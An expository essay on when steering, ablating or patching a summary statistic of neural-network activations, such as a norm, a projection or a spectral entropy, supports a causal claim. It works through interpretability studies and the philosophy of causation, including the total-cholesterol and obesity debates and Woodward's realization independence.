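# When intervening on a summary statistic of activations validates a causal explanation

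## Summary statistics of activations and what is inferred from changing them

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before it. An *activation* is the vector or matrix of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. In a language model, a position is one word or piece of a word in the text. Activations are large even in a small language model such as Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers and computes a vector of 2,048 numbers at every position in each layer.

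It is hard to tell what a network is doing from 2,048 separate activation values, so researchers often reduce them to one number. A *summary statistic* is a function T that maps an activation h, or a set of activations, to a single number s = T(h), such as the length of the vector or a measure of how many directions the activity spreads over. When a statistic rises and falls with some behaviour, researchers change the statistic and check whether the behaviour changes too. If it does, they tend to conclude that the statistic was a cause of the behaviour. This inference can be wrong because many different activations share the same value of the statistic, and they may affect the behaviour differently.

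Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that all the low-level causal facts about a network are already available, since its weights, activation functions and vectors account for every output. We still lack an explanation that a person can follow. They compare the problem to understanding the weather or an economy, where scientists group huge numbers of fine variables into a few coarse ones. A summary statistic is an easily computed candidate for such a *macro-variable*, a coarse variable whose value depends entirely on finer variables, as a total depends on its parts. Unlike meteorologists, network researchers can set any fine variable to exactly the value they choose. Experiments are therefore rarely hard to run, but it is hard to say which variable an experiment tested.

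### Four common statistics

The *norm* of a vector h is its length, ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + …). For example, the vector (0.6, 0.8) has norm √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.

A *projection* measures how far an activation lies along a chosen direction. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, uses one to study how a model selects the language of its answer. Srivastav collects activations from 20,000 pairs of sentences in two languages, such as English and Chinese, subtracts their mean μ, and runs a principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most. Of the top 150 directions, the one that best separates the two languages becomes the language axis, a unit vector d. The language coordinate of an activation is then z(h) = (h − μ)·d, a weighted sum of its entries after centring. The score of a linear *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a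 property of the input, is the same kind of weighted sum. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers and give the usual warning that finding information in a layer does not explain how the network uses it.

The other two statistics describe a matrix or a whole set of activations, and they take more building up. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a pair of directions (its singular vectors) and a strength (its singular value, σ). Plattner, Paischer and colleagues (2026), in *Meltdown*, who study networks that reconstruct 3D surfaces from scattered points, square the singular values and divide by the total to get each pattern's share of the energy:

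pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The *spectral entropy* is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the energy in pattern i. It is zero when one pattern has all the energy and largest when all the patterns have equal shares. For a matrix with singular values 3 and 1, the squares are 9 and 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.325 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Two equal singular values would give 0.693. The matrix that Plattner and colleagues study has 1,728 rows and 1,152 columns, so the statistic reduces almost two million numbers to one.

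*Effective dimension* is, roughly, the number of directions that a cloud of activations really occupies. A common measure is the *participation ratio*. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, compute it from the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix, which are the variances of the cloud along its principal directions:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

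The participation ratio is 10 for ten equal eigenvalues and close to 1 when a single eigenvalue dominates. For eigenvalues of 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.22. The activations then vary in two dimensions, but 90% of the variance is along one of them, so for most purposes they are roughly one-dimensional.

Effective dimension has no single official formula. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) lists the participation ratio alongside spectral entropy and a "stable rank", the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by the square of the largest. For eigenvalues 9 and 1, the stable rank is 82/81, or 1.01. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses an effective rank based on the entropy. The standard version is the exponential of the entropy, which here is 1.38. The same cloud therefore has an effective dimension of 1.01,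 1.22 or 1.38, depending on the formula. Ratzon and Barak also leave the singular values of a weight matrix unsquared in one of their formulas to simplify the algebra, and for singular values 3 and 1 this changes the participation ratio from 1.22 to 1.6. Anyone who claims that "dimension" causes something has to specify which measure they mean.

All these formulas contain only singular values or eigenvalues, so rotating the singular vectors in any way changes neither the participation ratio nor the spectral entropy. Suppose a cloud of activations has variance 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Rotating it by 90 degrees swaps the variances, but the participation ratio is still 1.22 and the spectral entropy is still 0.325. Yet if the next layer depends mainly on the first coordinate, the variance along the coordinate it depends on has fallen from 9 to 1.

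The *realizers* of a value s of a summary statistic T are all the activations h with T(h) = s. For a vector of 2,048 numbers, fixing the norm or a projection imposes one equation, which leaves 2,047 dimensions free.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Researchers change activations in three main ways. *Steering* adds a vector to the activation. Srivastav replaces h with h + αΔd, where Δ is the average distance between the two languages along the axis and α sets the strength of the change. *Ablation* removes or neutralizes part of the activation. Srivastav subtracts the component along the axis, giving h − z(h)d, which sets the language coordinate to zero and leaves everything orthogonal to the axis unchanged. *Patching* replaces all or part of an activation with the corresponding values from another run of the network. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention and note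 that other researchers also use "patching" for ablation and steering.

When Srivastav steered Qwen at layer 18 with α = 5, the answers to English prompts were 99.4% in Chinese characters. Random vectors of the same length, added at the same place, produced 2.7%. These vectors are a *matched control*, a comparison intervention tuned to equal the main one in some chosen quantity, and they rule out the explanation that any vector of that size would have had the same effect. Ablating the axis at the last layer cut the Chinese share of answers to Chinese prompts from 89% to 17.6%.

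*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) takes the same precaution when editing a spectrum. (An attention sink is a position that draws a large share of a model's attention regardless of its content.) The researchers edit the leading singular values of an activation, choosing the dose that gives the edit its intended size. As a control, they make random edits of the same size to the spectrum. In both studies, the control matches the size of the edit, which is different from matching the value of the statistic that the edit was meant to change.

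### When the number moves and the output follows

A respected philosophical view, interventionism, supports inferring causes from such experiments. It holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes causes as handles for manipulating their effects. A barometer reading correlates with storms because both depend on air pressure, but moving the needle does not bring on a storm, so the reading does not cause storms.

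An *intervention* is a change imposed on a variable from outside, so that what follows can be credited to that variable. A change does not qualify if it affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the variable. For example, giving patients an inert drug may speed their recovery through the placebo effect, not through the drug itself. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward also asks that the change in the outcome be regular, so for a coarse variable, it should hardly matter which realizer produces the value.

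Scaling an activation vector can make its norm appear to drive a network's output when it doesn't. Suppose a toy network has two hidden units, h = (h₁, h₂), and its output is y = h₁, so the second unit has no effect. At h = (0.6, 0.8), the norm is 1 and y = 0.6. Doubling the vector raises the norm to 2 and y to 1.2, halving it gives 0.5 and 0.3, and tripling it gives 3 and 1.8. These points fall on a straight line because scaling the vector also scales h₁, but an experimenter who doesn't know that y = h₁ could conclude that the norm drives the output.

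But across all activations with norm 2, the output y takes every value from −2 to 2. For example, y is 0 at (0, 2) and −1.2 at (−1.2, 1.6). Raising only the idle unit, to about 1.91, also brings the norm to 2 but leaves y at its original value of 0.6.

If an activation has length r and angle θ, the output is y = r cos θ. Changing r while holding θ fixed changes y, unless cos θ is zero. The length is therefore a cause by the bare criterion, which asks only for *some* intervention that changes the output. That conclusion seems right, and it is why the bare criterion is too weak for the purpose. An experimenter who only multiplies the activation unintentionally holds its angle fixed, so the straight line describes only activations that point in that direction. Starting from (0.8, 0.6), the slope is 0.8 instead of 0.6. Starting from (−0.6, 0.8), increasing the norm reduces the output. The Stanford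 Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that "if an intervention set X to x, Y would be y" most naturally covers all such interventions in the relevant background conditions, not only the one performed. On that reading, "setting the norm to 2 makes the output 1.2" is false.

In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose the norm of a language model's activations as a signal of how intensely it is reasoning. Their correlational evidence is good. They identified "reasoning features" with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Across four models, the rank correlation between a layer's norm and the activity of these features ranged from 0.84 to 0.88. For the causal test, they selected activations in the last quarter of the layers whose norm exceeded a threshold and multiplied them by 0.1.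 Scores on reasoning benchmarks fell severely, much further than when they shrank the activations of the same proportion of randomly chosen tokens. They call this "strong causal evidence" for a functional tie between the norm and reasoning.

If multiplying high-norm activations by 0.1 affects a model more than doing the same to randomly chosen ones, that is strong evidence that the high-norm activations matter, but much weaker evidence that their norm does. The multiplication shrinks a vector's projection onto every direction by the same factor as its norm, so the later layers could have been relying on any of those projections. The random baseline does not separate these possibilities, because the edit moves each vector by nine tenths of its length and so moves high-norm activations further than typical ones. The selected tokens also differ in content, and include words such as "if" and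 "but" that mark the structure of an argument.

In one of their methods for improving performance, Zhang and colleagues raise the norm differently, by adding an earlier high-norm activation to the current one. But they pick the earlier activation closest in direction to the current one, so this is also close to plain scaling. A more useful edit would bring the norm to the same value while changing the vector's direction. They acknowledge that the norm is "not a complete or one-dimensional characterization of reasoning".

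### Site, statistic, mechanism

Such experiments might support three claims, each stronger than the last. The site claim is that changing the activation at this layer and position changes the behaviour. The statistic claim is that the value of T is what matters about the activation there, so other activations with the same value of T would have the same effect. The mechanism claim is that the unmodified network produces the behaviour through T on ordinary inputs. Almost any successful intervention supports the site claim. Whether intervening on a summary statistic validates a causal explanation depends on the statistic claim, and most of the difficulty is in establishing that claim.

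*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between site and mechanism using the example of refusal, a model's declining to answer a harmful request. If replacing the activations at some layer makes a model refuse, researchers can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will carry over to new ways of tricking the model. One reason for caution, given in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), is that a patch can reproduce an output through disconnected and dormant components, so its success need not reveal the network's natural computation.

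Plattner and colleagues had to sort out all three claims in a single case. In the networks they study, a tiny shift of the input points can break the reconstructed surface into hundreds of pieces. They patched 512 places where information about the points enters one of these networks. The healthy activation restored a connected surface at exactly one of them, an attention output at the first step of generation. That establishes the site, although patching the unhealthy activation into a healthy run did not break the surface.

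At this site the spectral entropy rose smoothly as the input moved towards failure, and patching brought it back down. Plattner and colleagues built a repair that concentrates the singular values, which lowers the entropy, and it rescued 98.3% of one network's failures on a collection of scanned household objects. But other edits that pushed the entropy above and below its healthy value rescued nothing. Removing the main directions in which healthy and unhealthy activations differ rescued every run they tried and left the entropy almost unchanged. They conclude that the entropy "co-moves with the directional commit but does not cause it". On their account, the repair works because concentrating the singular values also suppresses the harmful directions.

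## Setting a total without fixing its parts

Theories of causal inference usually assume that when an ideal intervention sets a variable to a value, how it does so doesn't matter. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, the philosophers of science Spirtes and Scheines (2004) argue that it often does, and they trace the problem to variables that scientists define in terms of other variables. Two decades before the experiments on spectral entropy, they used a medical example to show that different ways of changing the same number can have different effects.

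Their main example is total cholesterol, the sum of HDL cholesterol, which protects against heart disease, and LDL cholesterol, which causes it. Suppose researchers who know only about the total find that it is associated with heart disease, and recommend low-cholesterol diets. Different diets change HDL and LDL in different proportions, so trials of them give different results. Setting the total to a given level is an *ambiguous manipulation* because it specifies the value of one variable but leaves the underlying causal variables undetermined.

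Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this with invented numbers. HDL and LDL are each either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other. The table shows the probability of heart disease in two versions of the example, and the probability of a "Disease 1" that depends only on HDL.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Heart disease, first example | Heart disease, second example | Disease 1 |
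|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| High | High | High | 8% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In the first example, someone who only observes the population finds that the risk of heart disease at a medium total is

(0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1) / 0.44 = 0.268 / 0.44 ≈ 0.61.

But giving a person a medium total produces a risk of 0.8 if only LDL is raised and 0.1 if only HDL is raised, and neither matches 0.61. The risk in the whole population is 0.484, so a programme that brought everyone to a medium total could cut heart disease by about four fifths or increase it by about two thirds.

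No confounder affects both cholesterol and the heart here. Dong (2022) points out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that the usual statistical adjustments therefore cannot remove the problem. Holding HDL fixed while changing the total doesn't help either, because that is the same as intervening on LDL.

### Why a randomized trial misleads

Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to answer what effect setting the total to medium has. One could report all the possible results, 0.1 or 0.8. One could assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching a medium total and average over them, so that someone who thought the two equally likely would answer 0.45. One could answer "can't tell". Or one could report a single figure, such as 0.1, without indicating that others are possible. They call this last answer misleading, and a randomized clinical trial would produce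 it.

Suppose the trial uses a drug that brings people to a medium total by raising HDL. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike in everything except the drug, so the drug did cause the fall in risk to 0.1. But everyone in the treated group took the same drug, so the data can't show that another drug could have reached the same total with a risk of 0.8. Recruiting more patients would only narrow the error bars around 0.1, and a second team using the same drug would find the same risk.

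The experiment on the norm and reasoning lowered the norm in only one way, by multiplying high-norm activations by 0.1. Running it on thousands more prompts would make us more certain that scores drop, but it wouldn't show what happens when the norm falls by other means.

### Determinate effects

In the second example, both ways of reaching a medium total give a risk of 0.3. Spirtes and Scheines call an effect *determinate* when, as here, every way of setting the variable to a given value has the same effect on the outcome. Any drug that brings the total to medium therefore gives a risk of 0.3, and the observed risk among people whose total is already medium is also 0.3.

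But the same manipulation has an indeterminate effect on Disease 1. The probability of Disease 1 is 0.9 if a drug reaches the medium total by raising HDL, and 0.2 if it does so by raising LDL. Whether a manipulation is ambiguous therefore depends on the effect, and it makes little sense to ask whether total cholesterol is a good causal variable without specifying the effect. Likewise, a researcher who shows that a statistic has a determinate effect on a network's accuracy has not yet learned anything about its effect on the language the network answers in.

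Ambiguity also depends on the value to which the total is set. Low and high totals each have only one realizer in this simplified example, so a trial that compared them would find risks of 0.4 and 0.3 in the first example whatever drugs it used. The researchers could correctly conclude that a high total is slightly safer than a low one, but they would still not know what a medium total does. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* (2026), a paper on liver transplants, describes a similar imbalance, arguing that donated livers differ in quality while there is only one way of not receiving a transplant. The unambiguous value for the norm of an activation is zero, because only the zero vector has that norm.

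Determinate effects are probably rare. Methods for inferring causes from data generally assume *faithfulness*, which means that any independence between two variables in the data results from the causal structure rather than a numerical coincidence. Spirtes and Scheines note that determinate effects violate this assumption. HDL and LDL each act on the heart, so the two risks at a medium total could have differed, and they match only because the example sets both to 0.3. To allow for determinate effects, Spirtes and Scheines have to relax faithfulness.

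This suggests that when the parts act separately, it would be a remarkable coincidence for their total to have an exactly determinate effect. A determinate effect is much less remarkable when the mechanism responds only to the total. A bathroom scale, for example, shows the same reading for an 80-kilogram person however much of that weight is fat. Anyone who claims that a summary statistic has a determinate effect on a network should be able to identify a mechanism that responds only to that statistic, or should have tested many different sets of activations that give it the same value.

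### How a total misleads causal search

Ambiguous variables can also mislead algorithms that infer causal structure from observational data, without any intervention. Many of these algorithms check which variables are correlated and which correlations appear or disappear when a third variable is held constant. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show that including total cholesterol can make such an algorithm infer causation in the wrong direction.

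Spirtes and Scheines add a Disease 2 that depends only on LDL. Its probability is 0.3 when LDL is low and 0.8 when LDL is high. Half the population has Disease 2, and the proportion is the same among people with and without Disease 1 because HDL and LDL are independent. But among people with a medium total, 78% of those without Disease 1 have Disease 2, compared with 49% of those with Disease 1. This happens because a person with a medium total and no Disease 1 probably has low HDL and therefore high LDL.

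When two unrelated variables become correlated once a third is held constant, they usually both cause the third. Rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated, but if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained. The algorithm therefore infers that the two diseases cause high cholesterol, and predicts that setting the total will have no effect on either disease. That prediction is false, because reaching a medium total by raising HDL would increase the probability of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9. When Spirtes and Scheines allow for ambiguous manipulations, the prediction changes from "none" to "can't tell", which is less informative but not false.

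Casini and colleagues propose detecting the variable responsible with independent component analysis, a statistical technique that separates data into independent sources of variation. Unlike an ordinary variable, a total has no variation beyond what it inherits from its parts. They prove that if a variable produces the pattern above and has no variation of its own, it must be ill-defined relative to the other variables in the study. The technique requires data that are not normally distributed and several assumptions about the causal structure. Researchers who compute a norm or an entropy already know that it is a function of the activation, so they don't need this test. But they can still make the same mistake if they put the statistic into a causal diagram as if it were another independent component of the network.

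### Does obesity shorten life?

Epidemiologists have long argued about the same issue. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) criticized the many observational studies that estimate a strong effect of obesity on mortality. These studies compare people by body mass index (BMI), weight divided by height squared, without specifying what would change anyone's BMI. Different methods of changing it may lead to different mortality, even if they bring the same person to the same BMI. Hernán and Taubman concluded that such studies violate *consistency*, which they consider necessary for meaningful causal inference. Consistency requires that people who happen to have a BMI of 25 have the same outcomes they would have had if someone had assigned them that BMI.

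Diet and exercise might lead to different mortality at the same BMI for either of two reasons. Exercise might strengthen the heart directly, which would lengthen life even if the person's weight stayed the same. Or BMI might lump together kinds of fat that have different effects. Dong calls an intervention with the first problem *ham-handed* and a variable with the second *heterogeneous*. Obesity may still be a good causal variable if the intervention is ham-handed, and researchers can try to estimate the direct benefit of exercise and subtract it. But even an ideal intervention on a heterogeneous variable has no single effect, so researchers may have to replace the variable with its parts.

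Dong argues that Hernán and Taubman established only that interventions on obesity are ham-handed. Dong seems right about their argument, but BMI may well have both problems. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, a commentary defending their side, asks whether people who hypothetically lost weight lost it from the waist or the hips, and cites cardiovascular evidence that the consequences would differ.

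Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects the criticism altogether. Pearl's do(X = x) denotes the smallest hypothetical intervention that gives X the value x and leaves everything else intact, including the processes that respond to X. On this view, the side effects of exercise are attributed to exercise, not obesity, and the effect of obesity is well defined whether or not anyone can produce obesity without side effects. Pearl compares obesity to the air pressure in a tyre, which we can change only by changing the volume, temperature or amount of gas. Nobody thinks this makes it meaningless to say that tyre pressure affects how bumpy a ride is.

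This answers the worry about side effects well, but it doesn't settle what effect setting a total has. Pearl concedes that BMI is a coarse proxy and that obesity should ideally be a vector of many factors, so the X in do(X = x) is that vector. When X is a single number that many vectors share, many minimal interventions can set it. Pearl makes the same point about partly specified actions such as "paint the wall red or blue", which give a range of values unless one adds assumptions. "Set total cholesterol to medium" is an action of this kind, so the answer in Pearl's framework is also 0.1 or 0.8. The difficulty doesn't arise for tyre pressure because the ride depends on the pressure and hardly at all on whether heat or extra gas produced it.

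Researchers who edit activations come close to Pearl's ideal experimenter, but an instruction to set the norm to 2 still doesn't specify which activation they should write.

### Meaningless, or an average?

Hernán has questioned the point of estimating an ill-defined effect, since neither scientists nor policymakers could use the result. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, quote this remark and object that such an attitude would restrict the questions epidemiologists may ask. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), responding to critics in an *Authors’ Reply*, also ask what makes an intervention well defined. Even a seemingly definite intervention such as "exercise for an hour a day" covers both swimming and weightlifting, which may well affect mortality differently. If every unspecified detail made a causal claim meaningless,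 hardly any causal claim about human health would be meaningful.

VanderWeele and Hernán (2011) give a more moderate answer in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*. They consider an operation that any of three surgeons might perform. Let Y(a, k) be a patient's outcome under version k of treatment a. *Treatment variation irrelevance* holds if Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every patient and every pair of versions. This condition is stricter than Spirtes and Scheines's determinacy, which requires only equal probabilities of the outcome. Like determinacy, it can hold for one outcome and fail for another.

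Even if the surgeons differ in skill, an ordinary estimate of the effect of surgery has a causal meaning. It is the average result if everyone had the operation from the surgeon they would have had under current arrangements. Researchers can estimate this without knowing who operated on whom, but in an observational study they have to adjust for anything that influences both who has surgery and who performs it, such as the patient's health plan. This average is probably the most useful number for a patient who cannot choose a surgeon.

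An average effect describes only the mix of arrangements it was taken over. VanderWeele and Hernan warn that "treatment is on average better than control" is ambiguous even when a trial supports it. If doctors rarely use the best version of the control, giving that version to everyone might work better than any version of the treatment.

VanderWeele and Hernan extend the analysis to coarse variables, where the version of a treatment determines its category. For example, a person who exercises for 43 minutes falls into the category "at least 30 minutes". They prove that, without unmeasured confounding, the adjusted difference between two such categories equals the result of a hypothetical trial in which each person receives a version drawn at random from those that similar people in the assigned category already have. In their example of 229 older adults in Chicago, scoring above 35 on a loneliness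 scale from 20 to 80 was associated with 2.44 more points on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms. They admit that nobody could realistically carry out the corresponding trial. But researchers could run such a trial on a neural network by recording activations that have a given value of a statistic on ordinary inputs and patching them in at random.

The observed risk of 0.61 therefore does describe an intervention. It is what would happen if someone brought people to a medium total by giving 73% of them high LDL and 27% high HDL, the proportions already found among people with a medium total. More generally, if a procedure reaches the medium total through high LDL in a fraction q of people, the risk is

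0.8q + 0.1(1 − q).

An ambiguous causal claim is incomplete until someone specifies the procedure, and then it is an average over versions. That average works for predicting what will happen if people keep using the same procedure. In this example, though, it is a poor explanation of why anyone with a medium total gets heart disease, because q can move the risk from 0.1 to 0.8 while the total stays the same.

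Most coarse variables are less extreme than this. The online essay *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* notes that countless arrangements of atoms can realize the same LDL level, and that LDL is a good variable as long as the differences between them don't affect the heart. LDL may not fully meet that condition, since an encyclopedia article that Pearl reproduces links smaller LDL particles especially closely to arterial disease. Dong thinks scientists should tolerate some heterogeneity in exchange for variables that are general and easy to measure, and that they can often reduce it by narrowing the claim. For example, two habitats with equal biodiversity can differ in stability because their species interact differently, but biodiversity may still be a well-defined cause of stability among ecosystems with similar interactions. Similarly, the norm in the toy network had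 a consistent effect only among activations that pointed the same way.

Yanovski and colleagues, quoted in *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* (2023), propose randomly assigning people to several treatments that cause weight loss through different mechanisms. If the treatments improve health by similar amounts, it becomes reasonable to credit the weight loss itself. This evidence is stronger the more the treatments differ in how they change the parts that might matter. If five drugs all reached a medium cholesterol total by raising LDL, they would all give a risk of 0.8, but this would not show that the total itself determines the risk.

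## What a coarse variable must do to count as a cause

Woodward holds that a coarse variable causes an outcome only if all, or almost all, realizers of a given value affect that outcome in the same way. This requirement rules out ambiguous manipulations.

Let Y be the outcome, and let h and h′ be any two admissible activations with T(h) = T(h′) = s. *Realization independence* holds at s if

P(Y | do(h)) = P(Y | do(h′)),

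where do(h) means that an experimenter sets the activation to h. "Admissible" leaves room for ignoring some activations, such as those the network would never produce, though researchers disagree about which ones to ignore. The condition is close to Spirtes and Scheines's determinacy, but Woodward tolerates a few exceptions. It requires the same distribution of outcomes rather than the same outcome every time, so it can hold for a language model that picks its words partly at random.

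Realization independence holds trivially if no intervention on the activation changes the outcome Y. Woodward therefore also requires that some change in the coarse variable's value changes Y.

For a network with output y = f(h), realization independence at every value means that f(h) = g(T(h)) for some function g, so T(h) alone determines the output. When T is the norm, a network that computes y = h₁² + h₂² meets this condition, since y = ‖h‖². For example, the activations (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) both have norm 1, and both give y = 1. The earlier toy network, with y = h₁, fails the condition because the same two activations give 0.6 and 1.

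### Temperature and pressure

Woodward's main example of a variable that passes is the temperature of a gas. A complete description of the gas needs three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its momentum, or more than 10²⁴ numbers. Temperature depends only on the average kinetic energy, so an enormous number of arrangements have the same temperature. But if we heat a gas in a rigid container to a given temperature, the pressure is the same whichever arrangement we produce.

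A simple model of a gas explains why. When a molecule of mass m and speed v bounces off a wall, it delivers a push proportional to mv, and it comes back to hit the wall again at a rate proportional to v. Its contribution to the pressure is therefore proportional to mv², which is twice its kinetic energy. The contributions add up, so for a gas in volume V,

pressure × V = ⅔ × total kinetic energy.

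The wall responds only to the molecules' total energy, so four with energies 1, 1, 1 and 1 affect it as much as four with energies 0, 0, 2 and 2.

There are exceptions. For example, if every molecule moved exactly left and right, none would ever strike the floor. According to Woodward, such cases have measure zero, meaning a randomly chosen arrangement has probability zero of being one.

Physics has a standard way of measuring how large a set of molecular arrangements is, which gives "almost all" a definite meaning, but there is no such standard for activations. Consider a network with 2,048 hidden units whose output is just the first of them, y = h₁. If we choose activations of norm 2 at random, with every direction equally likely, about 95% of them give an output between −0.09 and 0.09, because a random direction in so many dimensions has only a small component along any one coordinate.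 An experimenter who tested only random activations would conclude that nearly all activations of norm 2 have much the same effect. But the output can be anything from −2 to 2, and if the network's own activations usually point along the first coordinate, the random tests would almost never include activations like them.

### Conditional irrelevance

Realization independence is a special case of *conditional irrelevance*. Suppose L is a set of fine variables, U is a smaller set of coarse ones, and E is the outcome we want to explain. Interventions on either L or U can change E. L is irrelevant to E conditional on U if, once an intervention has fixed U, further interventions on L that are consistent with that value of U do not change E.

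Conditional irrelevance gives realization independence when L is the activation h and U is a single statistic T(h). An intervention on h that keeps T(h) = s only replaces one realizer of s with another, so conditional irrelevance requires all realizers of s to have the same effect.

The general condition also covers sets of coarse variables. Woodward's example is chemistry, where the mass and charge of a nucleus capture nearly all of its effect on how atoms combine. Or suppose a network with 2,048 units computes y = h₁/‖h‖, which is roughly what the normalization step in many language models does. Fixing only the norm or only h₁ doesn't fix y, but fixing both does, and the other 2,046 dimensions make no difference. So a statistic that doesn't meet the condition by itself may still belong to a small set that does.

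Woodward (2023), in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, describes the coarse variables as "screening off" the fine ones. Statisticians use this phrase for correlations that vanish when a third variable is held constant, but Woodward defines it by what would happen under interventions. The difference is important for networks. Suppose every activation the toy network produces on ordinary inputs points in the same direction. The norm then predicts y perfectly, so it screens off everything else in the statistical sense. It still fails conditional irrelevance, because an intervention can change y by changing the direction while the norm stays fixed, but no amount of data from ordinary inputs would reveal this.

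Conditional irrelevance also comes in degrees. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, complains that discussions often treat the independence of higher-level sciences from physics as all or nothing. Woodward suggests several ways to relax the condition. It might hold only for the most likely values, only after rapid fluctuations have died down, or only approximately, so that U accounts for most of the variation in E that L accounts for. In the first cholesterol example, the total accounts for only about 23% of the variance in risk that HDL and LDL together account for, so it fails even this weaker test. But that figure depends on the population. If everyone had low HDL, the total would account for all of the variance, although raising HDL would be just as beneficial. Woodward acknowledges that relaxing the condition lets some ambiguous manipulations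 back in.

Like determinacy, conditional irrelevance depends on the outcome in question. Temperature and pressure screen off molecular details from much of the large-scale behaviour of a gas, but not from its specific heat, the energy needed to warm it by one degree. Explaining specific heats takes quantum mechanics. Other theories need only a little molecular information. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of a fluid without tracking its molecules, but they take as given its viscosity, which the molecules determine. Woodward warns that details we can ignore for one effect may matter for another that seems very similar.

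### Proportionality

When conditional irrelevance holds, we can explain an outcome with the coarse variables and lose nothing, but this doesn't make the coarse explanation better than a detailed one. Many philosophers have wanted a reason to prefer the coarse explanation, and the most popular candidate is *proportionality*, the idea that a cause should include just enough detail for its effect. Its best-known defender, Stephen Yablo, imagines a pigeon trained to peck only at red objects, which sees a crimson target and pecks. Yablo holds that the target's redness caused the pecking and that "crimson" is too specific, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red.

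In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies give a two-part test for causation. In relevantly similar situations, the effect must be present whenever the cause is present, and absent whenever the cause is absent. Suppose a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 milligrams and cures patients at 150 or more. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. "More than 50 milligrams" fails the first part, since 100 milligrams doesn't cure anyone. "Exactly 150 milligrams" fails the second, since patients who take 200 also recover. "At least 150 milligrams" passes both.

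The exact dose satisfies realization independence, since all patients on the same dose have the same result. Realization independence only rules out grouping states that have different effects, while proportionality also rules out separating states that have the same effect. A complete activation satisfies realization independence automatically, because its only realizer is itself, but it usually contains far more detail than proportionality allows.

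*Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (Woodward, 2008) discusses an experiment in which Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded individual neurons in monkeys' parietal reach region, a part of the brain that encodes plans to reach for things. Their program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. An average firing rate is a summary statistic, and many different sequences of firing produce the same average.

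Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, a particular firing pattern N realizes that intention, and the monkey reaches. According to List and Menzies, the intention caused the reach and N did not. Had N been absent, some other pattern would have realized the same intention and the monkey would still have reached, so N fails the second part of their test. If only N could have produced that exact movement, N would count as the cause instead of the intention. They use the example against the argument that physical causes leave mental states with no causal role.

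The recordings show that firing rates carry information about where the monkey will reach, but they don't establish the crucial step, that different firing patterns with the same average would produce the same reach. Someone would have to impose those patterns to find out. List and Menzies acknowledge that they assumed the reach would be the same, and defend the assumption as natural because people expect causal relations to survive modest changes in circumstances. This may be reasonable for everyday intentions, but it is much less reasonable for a statistic that a researcher chose because it was easy to compute.

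List and Menzies's test is also more lenient than Woodward's in one respect, because it considers only the closest alternatives to what actually happened. If a network's output stays the same under small changes to an activation that keep its norm constant, the norm can pass their test even if rotating the activation by 90 degrees would change the output completely. Woodward's condition also covers the rotated activation.

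### Does proportionality pick the right level of detail?

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality doesn't always favor the better explanation. Woodward's earlier version of proportionality required each value of the cause to match a different value of the effect. Franklin-Hall considers a pigeon that pecks at red things and a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so this variable matches the effect as well as "red or not red" does, although it is obviously a worse explanation.

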